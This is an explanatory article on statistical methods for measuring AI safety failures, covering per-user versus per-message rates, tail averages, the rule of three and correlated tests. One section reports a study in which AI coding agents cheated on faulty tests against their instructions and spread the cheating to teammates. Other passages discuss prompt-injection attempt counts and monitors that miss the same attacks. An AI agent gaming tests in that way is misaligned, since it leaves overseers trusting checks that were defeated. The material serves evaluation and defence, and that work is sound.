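If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked (d), the attacker succeeds 9% of the time and makes about 18 attempts on average. With 100 attempts and no detection, the chance of success would be 39%. The 9% figure holds only if a block keeps the attacker out. Someone who can open a new account in a minute effectively has more attempts.

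Nobody can block attacks on a model that people can download and run on their own computers. For these models, the evaluator should measure as many attempts as the budget allows and report whether the success rate is still rising at the last attempt.

An attacker who puts a prompt injection on a public web page may get only one attempt at each agent, but every agent that reads the page is a potential victim. If 100,000 agents read it and the attack works 0.2% of the time, about 200 of them will follow the malicious instruction. The per-attempt average is the right measure here because the company needs to know the expected number of victims rather than the chance that there is at least one.

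In ordinary use, the number of attempts depends on how often the same task recurs. An agent that runs the same job every night makes 365 attempts a year, so a failure rate of 0.1% per run gives about a 31% chance of at least one failure in that year. A person who asks a chatbot a medical question may press "regenerate" once or twice, so two or three attempts would be enough to estimate that person's risk.

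An evaluator who cannot tell which case applies can report the rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Publishing the number of successes and runs for each scenario is better, because readers can then calculate the rate for any number of attempts up to the number of runs.

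## Summarise across users: quantiles, tail averages and worst groups

A company can report how common a problem is among messages or among users, and one figure can be several times the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both figures for three signs of distress in ChatGPT users.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
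|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

Possible psychosis or mania appears in one message in 10,000, but in about one user in 1,400 each week. The suicide row uses two definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With the broader definition for both, the ratio of the share of users to the share of messages would be at least 3.

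The ratio depends on how concentrated the messages are:

flagged messages per affected user = (share of messages / share of users) × average messages per user.

If the average user sends 25 messages a week, a user who shows signs of psychosis or mania sends about 3.6 messages a week with those signs, and a user who shows signs of attachment sends about 5. These estimates are rough because OpenAI rounded the shares, and the first could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

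At 800 million weekly users, the user shares equal about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two rows, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new shares. If the old shares still hold, the 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 would include 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other two rows.

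The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share could range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

### Failures among the people at risk

These shares measure how many users are in distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. To calculate that failure rate, an evaluator has to divide failures by the number of people or conversations at risk. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A language model flagged sessions that might involve suicide or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed flagged sessions that the app's own classifier had missed. In three conversations, the user mentioned self-harm and received no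 crisis resources.

Three failures are 0.015% of all conversations but 0.38% of the flagged ones, which implies about 790 flagged sessions. The larger figure is more relevant to someone at risk but is probably still too low. If half of the flagged sessions involved no real risk, the rate among the rest would be 0.76%. The audit also could not count failures that the flagging model missed. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

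OpenAI estimates that an update to its default model cut undesired responses by 65% to 80% in real conversations of the three kinds. It doesn't give the starting rate, and a 70% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. Its test scores don't provide the rate in real conversations either, because OpenAI chose test cases that models tend to fail on. The updated model responded as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, but multiplying the other 8% by 560,000 users wouldn't estimate how many of them received undesired responses.

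Conversations are a third possible denominator. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can distort people's beliefs and decisions, found markers of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. It estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 such conversations daily. These could come from 300,000 people with one conversation each or 30,000 people with ten, and the two cases call for different responses.

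### Heavy users and message averages

People use chatbots very unevenly. American children in a study of nearly 6,500 smartphone users averaged a few minutes a day or less on chatbots, but some spent more than 40 minutes (Milton, *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*). OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 2% spent three hours on it every day and the average were 15 minutes, that 2% would account for about a quarter of the total time.

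An average over messages gives most of its weight to such people. An evaluator can calculate the average in two ways:

message average = all failures / all messages

user average = sum of each user's own failure rate / number of users.

In a hypothetical service, 95 light users send 10 messages a week each and 5 heavy users send 500 each, so the heavy users send 72% of the messages.

| Who meets the failures | Message average | User average |
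|---|---|---|
| Light users fail at 2%, heavy users at 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Light users fail at 0.1%, heavy users at 2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The service looks more than twice as safe in the first case as in the second when measured by messages, but almost ten times less safe when measured by users.

The message average can also improve without anyone becoming safer. In *Who's in Charge?*, software development accounted for about 40% of interactions and carried minimal risk, while riskier topics made up a smaller share. If programmers doubled their use, the message average would fall even if vulnerable users got the same replies as before.

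The message average is right for predicting the total number of failures. Averaging within users first is better for describing a typical user's experience, or for comparing two versions when a few heavy users might otherwise dominate the result. But this per-user average treats a 2% failure rate as equally bad for everyone, even though at that rate a light user in the example encounters one failure every five weeks and a heavy user encounters ten a week. For harms that add up, the evaluator should count failures per user per week as well as failure rates.

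### Quantiles and tail averages

Both averages can hide a badly served minority. To describe the minority, the evaluator can sort users by failure rate, or by number of failures, and summarise the worst end. Let L be the result for one user, with higher values worse, and let α be a share such as 95%. Then

quantile at α = the smallest value x such that at least a share α of users have L ≤ x

tail average at α = the mean of L over the worst 1 − α of users.

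Financial analysts call these value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that the tail average is also the result of a minimisation:

tail average at α = minimum over c of [c + average of max(L − c, 0) / (1 − α)].

The minimum occurs where c equals the quantile. The formula divides each user's excess over c by the size of the tail. A developer can use it to train or tune a system to lower the tail average without sorting the users again at every step. It also works when the tail isn't a whole number of users. For example, the worst 5% of 30 users is 1.5 users, so the worst user gets full weight and the next worst gets half.

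Systems A and B show how the summaries differ, since A's failures are spread evenly over its 100 users and B's all fall on one user.

| Summary of users' turn failure rates | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 1% | 0% |
| Average of the worst five users | 1% | 20% |
| Worst user | 1% | 100% |

For B, c is 0 and the average excess is 1%, so the formula gives 1% / 5%, or 20%. For A, c is 1% and nobody exceeds it, so the tail average is also 1%.

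The quantile doesn't depend on how large the values beyond it are. If B failed on every turn for five users instead of one, its 95th percentile would still be 0%, but its tail average would be 100%. If B also failed on every turn for a sixth user, the 95th percentile would jump to 100%. A limit on the 95th percentile therefore gives engineers no reason to help the worst-served 5% of users, and a strong reason to move a user from just above the cut-off to just below it.

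The tail average has a weaker form of the same problem when the affected group is much smaller than the tail. The worst 5% of 1.2 billion weekly users is 60 million people. Suppose a chatbot fails all of the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and nobody else.

| Summary | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.07% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1.4% |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 70% |

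The evaluator has to match the size of the tail to the smallest group that matters, or measure that group separately. A 5% tail is a convention from finance and has no special meaning for chatbots.

### The case for tail averages

The best-known theoretical objection to quantiles comes from Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four conditions that a measure of financial risk should meet. Applied to failures per user, these are:

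- Monotonicity: if every user has at least as many failures with one system as with another, the first system cannot get the better score.
- Translation: one extra failure for every user raises the score by one.
- Scaling: twice as many failures for every user doubles the score.
- Subadditivity: the score for two services together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.

Tail averages meet all four conditions, but quantiles can break the last one. Suppose 100 people use both the text and voice versions of an assistant. The text version fails four people ten times each, and the voice version fails four other people ten times each. The 95th percentile is 0 for each version, but 10 for the whole service, because eight people have now had ten failures. This is above the sum of the two separate percentiles, which is 0. The average of the worst five users is 8 for each version and 10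 for the whole service, which is below the sum of 16.

This matters when different teams are responsible for different features. The sum of their tail averages is an upper limit on the tail average for the whole service, but their 95th percentiles give no such limit, even if every team reports zero.

The mean and the maximum also meet the four conditions, so coherence alone isn't enough to choose a measure. The scaling condition is also questionable for some harms, because ten flattering replies to a deluded user may be more than twice as harmful as five.

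Quantiles have the practical advantage that a few faulty records barely affect them. If B's one badly served user was an employee deliberately provoking failures, the 95th percentile of 0% was the better summary and the tail average of 20% was a false alarm. Before publishing a tail average, the evaluator should read the worst users' records, which is feasible because a sample contains few such users.

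Chance also inflates the tail. Suppose 100 users have 100 turns each, and the system has a 1% chance of failing on any turn. Every user faces the same risk, but the worst five will have an average failure rate of about 3.4% by chance. The evaluator can check for this by using half of each user's conversations to identify the worst users, then measuring those users' failure rate in the other half. If they were only unlucky, that rate will be about 1%.

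### Individual risk and societal risk

Engineers who assess dangerous industrial sites also distinguish how badly a hazard affects one person from how many people it affects. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a particular person, usually the most exposed one. Societal risk covers accidents that kill many people at once.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out limits for both in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). These are its limits for individual risk.

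| Level | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk for either | 1 in 1 million |

Between the broadly acceptable level and the upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A hypothetical chatbot shows why it matters whose risk the evaluator measures. It has 1 billion users, and 1 in 10,000 of them is in a prolonged crisis. Each of those 100,000 people has 50 conversations a year about the crisis. One in 1,000 of these conversations contains a dangerous reply, and one in 100 dangerous replies leads to a death.

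- The risk for a person in crisis is 50 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times HSE's limit for the public.
- The average risk for all users is 1 in 20 million a year, well inside the broadly acceptable range.
- The expected number of deaths is 50 a year.

If the company doubled its user base with the same mix of people, the individual risks would stay the same but the number of deaths would double, so a limit on individual risk can't control total harm. A company can also meet a limit on total harm while a small group faces a high risk.

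Engineers show societal risk on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. HSE suggested that, for a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

The 50 deaths in the example would not break this limit, because they are 50 separate events with one death each. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a large accident is a single fault that affects many users at once, such as an update that makes the model encourage delusions. A company could draw an F-N curve for such faults, counting people seriously harmed instead of deaths. The figures below are invented.

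| Users harmed by one fault | Faults of this size per year | Faults at least this large per year (F) | Users harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.21 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Most of the expected harm comes from a fault that occurs once in a century. That harm depends on how the company tests updates, how gradually it releases them and how fast it can withdraw one, so testing one version of a model provides very little information about it.

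HSE's distinction is easier to apply to chatbots than its numbers are. Investigators can usually establish that an explosion killed someone, but it is much harder to establish how far a chatbot contributed to a suicide. A chatbot may also prevent some deaths, which a count of harmful replies does not include.

### Prevalence on social media

Social media companies have faced the choice of denominator for longer than AI companies. Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content:

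prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules / all content views.

Facebook (2019) defended prevalence by explaining that harm comes from people seeing content, and that a few posts get most of the views. A thousand hateful posts that nobody sees do less damage than one that goes viral. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) calls prevalence the best answer to how safe the platform is. Meta's *Sharing results* lists it as one of five measures in the company's regular enforcement reports.

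A complaint on behalf of 33 US states argued that a low share of views can coexist with a high share of people affected, Social Media Today reported. Meta said that only 10 or 11 in 10,000 views contained hate speech, but in an internal survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

Both sets of figures can be correct. If 10.5 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech and these are spread evenly, someone who looks at 200 posts has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one hateful post, and someone who looks at 2,000 has about an 88% chance. For people who scroll that much, the survey figures are lower than this. Hate speech may be concentrated on some users, or many people may overlook or forget it. The survey shows that Meta's prevalence figure is a poor guide to how many people are affected, but it doesn't show that the figure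 was wrong, because it relied on users' own idea of hate speech and also included discrimination.

Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* already distinguishes views from viewers, so one person who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views and one viewer. Meta could report harmful content the same way.

The argument for counting views is weaker for chatbots because few replies go viral. Most have only one reader, so prevalence is almost the same as the turn failure rate. The objection about concentration still applies in full.

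Comparisons over time may soon become harder. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would begin using AI tools to help measure prevalence and would include the results in its next reports. If prevalence then rises or falls sharply, readers will need to know how much of the change comes from the new method. Meta could show this by measuring prevalence over the same period with both the old and new methods.

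### Reporting the worst group

A tail average shows that some users fare badly, but not who they are. Worst-group reporting divides users into groups, for example by age or language, and gives each group's failure rate, highlighting the highest.

The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results. With enough ways of dividing people, some group will look bad by chance. If every group has 100 conversations and a true failure rate of 2%, the worst of ten groups will have a measured rate of about 4.4% on average, and the worst of 50 will have about 5.7%. A developer who reports more groups therefore looks worse, which discourages careful reporting.

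The remedy is to test the worst-looking group again with new conversations before drawing conclusions. Evaluators can also collect the same number of conversations from every group and weight the groups by their share of real use when calculating the overall rate. Merging small groups would reduce the noise, but it could hide the people the evaluator set out to find.

Teenagers are an obvious group to choose in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and limits on sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covered more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Conversations on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parents received no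 alerts.

OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. According to Geo News, the testers said some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. A dozen accounts are enough to show that alerts can fail, but too few to estimate how often they fail for teenagers in general. The average of 15 minutes a day, which OpenAI published on the same day, doesn't measure this either.

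With simulated users, evaluators can test the same groups on every model. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, published a study of more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 AI model variants, covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

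Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these percentages are not estimates for real users in crisis. The results also can't be divided very finely, because each pairing of a variant with a simulated user had only about four conversations, if every variant met every user equally often. That is enough to compare models, but an evaluator looking for the simulated user that one model serves worst would only see failure rates of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Grouping similar simulated users, such as everyone with psychosis, would give steadier estimates.

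### Harm to people who are not users

All of these summaries leave out people who never use the system. If someone uses an AI agent to send 1,000 fraudulent emails, a count of affected users includes at most the sender, who is not a victim. For such harms, the evaluator should count victims where possible, and otherwise count harmful outputs and the number of people each could reach.

User-level data are still useful here because they can show who causes the harm. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined harmful messages, most commonly grooming, that had slipped past the filters of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. A small number of users sent most of these messages and kept trying to get past the filters, sometimes by splitting a message over several turns. According to the study, Roblox mostly moderates one message at a time, which lets persistent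 offenders carry on.

An AI company could have the same problem. If 0.01% of accounts produce most of the scams, the shares of harmful messages and harmful users will both look tiny. The useful figure is the share of total harm that comes from the most active accounts, since the company can remove them.

### Privacy and linked conversations

To calculate user-level figures, the company must know which conversations belong to the same person. Linking conversations this way is sensitive, particularly when they are about mental health, but it can be necessary for safety because some risks are visible only across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless alone but worrying after an earlier conversation.

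OpenAI's solution is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs. A model writes these notes only in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes help ChatGPT respond to individual people, but an evaluator can't calculate a failure rate from them because they don't cover ordinary users.

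Sampling single messages protects privacy better but loses most of the information about users. If a user encountered ten failures, a random 1% sample of messages has a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them and a 0.4% chance of including two or more. This makes harm concentrated in a few users hard to distinguish from harm spread across many.

A better option is for the company to pick a small random sample of users, link each person's conversations for one week under a temporary code, count the failures and then delete the code. It would publish only the distribution, such as how many users had no failures, one failure or several. This limits how much the company learns about anyone, but it can't show harm that builds up over months. It also counts one person with two accounts as two people. For slow harms such as emotional dependence, the only option may be volunteers who agree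 to share a longer history, though they may differ from other users.

Publishing results for small groups might also let readers recognise individuals. Companies often withhold such results, so people in very small groups may be missing from public reports. An independent evaluator with access to the unpublished figures could at least check whether the results for any of those groups exceed a limit.

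### What protecting the worst-off costs others

A rule based only on outcomes for the worst-served users leaves out everyone else. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. Under a strict rule of that kind, a tiny gain for the worst-off person justifies a loss of any size to any number of other people.

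A milder version of the problem occurs with chatbots. Suppose a stricter filter lowers the failure rate of the worst-served 1% of users from 10% to 5%, but raises everyone else's from 1% to 1.2%, and all the failures are equally serious. The mean rises from 1.09% to 1.24%, so the mean favours the old filter and the tail average favours the new one. A combined score makes the trade-off explicit:

score = (1 − w) × mean + w × tail average,

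where w is the weight on the worst-served users. The new filter has the better score if w is more than about 3%. Someone who gives those users any substantial priority would therefore choose it, and someone who cares only about the total number of failures would not.

However, failures are rarely equally serious. If a stricter filter would protect the worst-served users from dangerous advice but give the others a few more unnecessary refusals, even someone who cares only about total harm might choose it. A very large number of small harms can still outweigh a rare serious one, so the evaluator should estimate both instead of assuming that protecting the worst-served users always matters more.

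Developers can sometimes avoid most of the trade-off by changing the system's behaviour only when there are signs of risk. OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. A filter that applies the same strict rule to everyone is likely to worsen ordinary conversations more.

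## Work out what a limited test can show about rare failures

The failures that matter most are often too rare to appear in a test. An evaluator can still use a test with no failures to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

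upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with no failures in 1,000 conversations is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean test would happen at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. Some researchers, including Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided interval instead. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, so a report should state which version it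 uses.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to common AI safety tests. The first column below is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and the second is the size of the largest test in the review.

| | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit after a clean test | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
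| Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| If it is 0.1% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| If it is 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | 0% |
| If it is 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 37% |

Passing all 520 AdvBench prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur also calculates how much this result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. Passing every prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, but only by 1.3 if it is between 0.1% and 0.05%.

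A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts, as long as the attack works much better on unsafe systems than on safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. When the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per prompt, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much. If the campaign also breaks 85% of safe systems, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

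### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli described this problem for software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

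Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from a military-style command system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

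One advantage AI evaluators have is that they can run thousands of conversations in parallel and faster than real time. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A monitor that rarely has to act is such a system.

Money and judging are likely to limit what a chatbot test can show. At one cent per conversation, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million conversations without a failure and costs $30,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion would cost $30 million. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of conversations, the $30,000 test would also produce 30,000 false alarms to check.

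### What earlier evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they derive

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of hours already completed without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. If we count conversations instead of hours, 1,000 clean ones give only about a 0.1% chance that the next million will also be clean.

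A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will also be sufficiently reliable is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

Later researchers developed a more cautious way to use expert opinion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with a single claim and an expert's confidence in it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the expert states only a partial belief and the analyst uses the most pessimistic full set of beliefs consistent with it.

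Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a chatbot fails in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the company wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic case is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. After n clean conversations,

confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after about 830 conversations, while the rule of three requires about 3,000. The size of the reduction depends entirely on what the expert believes before the test. An expert who starts out only 50% confident needs about 3,270 clean conversations. If the expert is 90% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, no number of clean conversations raises that confidence. This is because, in the most pessimistic case, the rate is either exactly 1 in 1,000 or just above it, and testing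 can't distinguish between the two.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that strong prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible, but adds that the tests must use the same version of the software. This is a serious obstacle for AI companies that update their models often. The record of an old version supports a new one only if the company has reason to believe the update made nothing worse.

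### Several conversations from the same user

The rule of three assumes independent conversations. When several come from one user, the usual correction is the design effect:

effective number of conversations = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same user. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. Weak correlation matters too if the groups are large. In one of Kaur's examples, 25 prompts from each template with a correlation of 0.1 carry only 29% of the information that their number suggests.

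Putting 182 into the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 1.6%. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each user has their own failure rate. For 100 users with ten clean conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a limit of about 1.0%. If each user's conversations either all fail or all succeed, the test has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%.

A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation, so the evaluator has to take a value from an earlier version or a similar test, or report the limit for several assumed correlations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. It finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

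Published results often lack the data for such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a failure. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate how often users would encounter a harmful response.

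### Resample whole users

When a test does contain failures, the evaluator can get an interval for almost any summary by resampling the data, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw users at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the conversations of each user drawn, and count a user twice if they were drawn twice.
3. Calculate the summary for this new set.
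4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

System B shows why step 2 matters, because its 1% turn failure rate comes entirely from one of its 100 users. Resampling single turns gives an interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, but resampling users gives 0% to 3%, because a resample may miss the badly served user or include them several times. The wider interval is the right one for predicting how B would treat a new group of 100 users.

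For a test built from prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep all the replies to each. When comparing two systems on the same prompts, the evaluator should keep both systems' results for each prompt together in every draw, so that a hard prompt affects both.

The bootstrap works badly for minimums and extreme quantiles because these depend on one or two users. The worst user in a sample of 100 appears in about 63% of resamples. B's worst-user failure rate is therefore 100% in about 63% of resamples and 0% in the rest, which gives a useless interval of 0% to 100%. No resample can contain a user worse than the worst one in the data, so a bootstrap interval may also leave out the true worst case.

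The only real way to catch failures that affect few users is to test more users. A sample needs 299 users to have a 95% chance of including anyone from the worst-served 1%, and about 3,000 for the worst 0.1%. The bootstrap also fails when a test has no failures, because every resample has none either and the interval is 0% to 0%. In that case, the evaluator should use the rule of three or a beta-binomial model.

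### Failures with a common cause

Combining safeguards may let an evaluator estimate rare failure rates from limited tests. If two monitors on an agent each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 attack in 10,000. An evaluator could then estimate the combined miss rate by testing each monitor separately with a few hundred attacks.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the monitors fail independently. Suppose 2% of attacks are hard, and each monitor misses a random half of those but catches all the others. Each monitor still misses 1% of attacks overall, but both miss the same 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% that multiplying gives. When one cause, such as a flaw in a shared model, defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

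Aircraft engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder for every team.

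Testing cannot easily show that safeguards are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two software versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has about a 92% chance of finding no joint failures. The evaluator should therefore test the safeguards together and apply the rule of three to the combined result.

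AI agents that work together can also pass failures on to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

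Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone could exaggerate the neighbours' influence, since the two groups may differ in other ways. But the smaller experiments changed only what agents saw, and they showed the same effect.

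A shared instruction had a similar effect without any contagion. When single agents read a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. A company that puts such a sentence in every agent's instructions raises the risk for all of them at once.

These results show that tests of single agents are a poor guide to teams. They also mean that 12 networks of 256 agents are closer to 12 independent observations than to 3,072. The size of the effect depends on the model, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study does not show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

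### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass/fail test treats a query that almost never produces a harmful reply the same as one that does so 1% of the time, if neither happens to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that a test has not yet shown. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and calculates three kinds of risk from these probabilities. The two right-hand columns of the table show invented sets of 100,000 queries.

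| Measure | Definition | Every query at 0.001% | One query at 90%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries above a threshold, here 50% | 0% | 0.001% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if each query gets one reply | 63% | 90% |

The first set contains no dangerous query, yet it will probably produce a failure.

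Jones and colleagues forecast these risks for a much larger number of queries by extrapolating from the worst queries in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution statisticians use for extreme values.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b.
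3. Set the share to 1/n, find the score on the line and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 0.1%. A line through these two points predicts 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000. The real method fits ten points, which reduces the influence of any one unusual query, but ten is still a small number of points.

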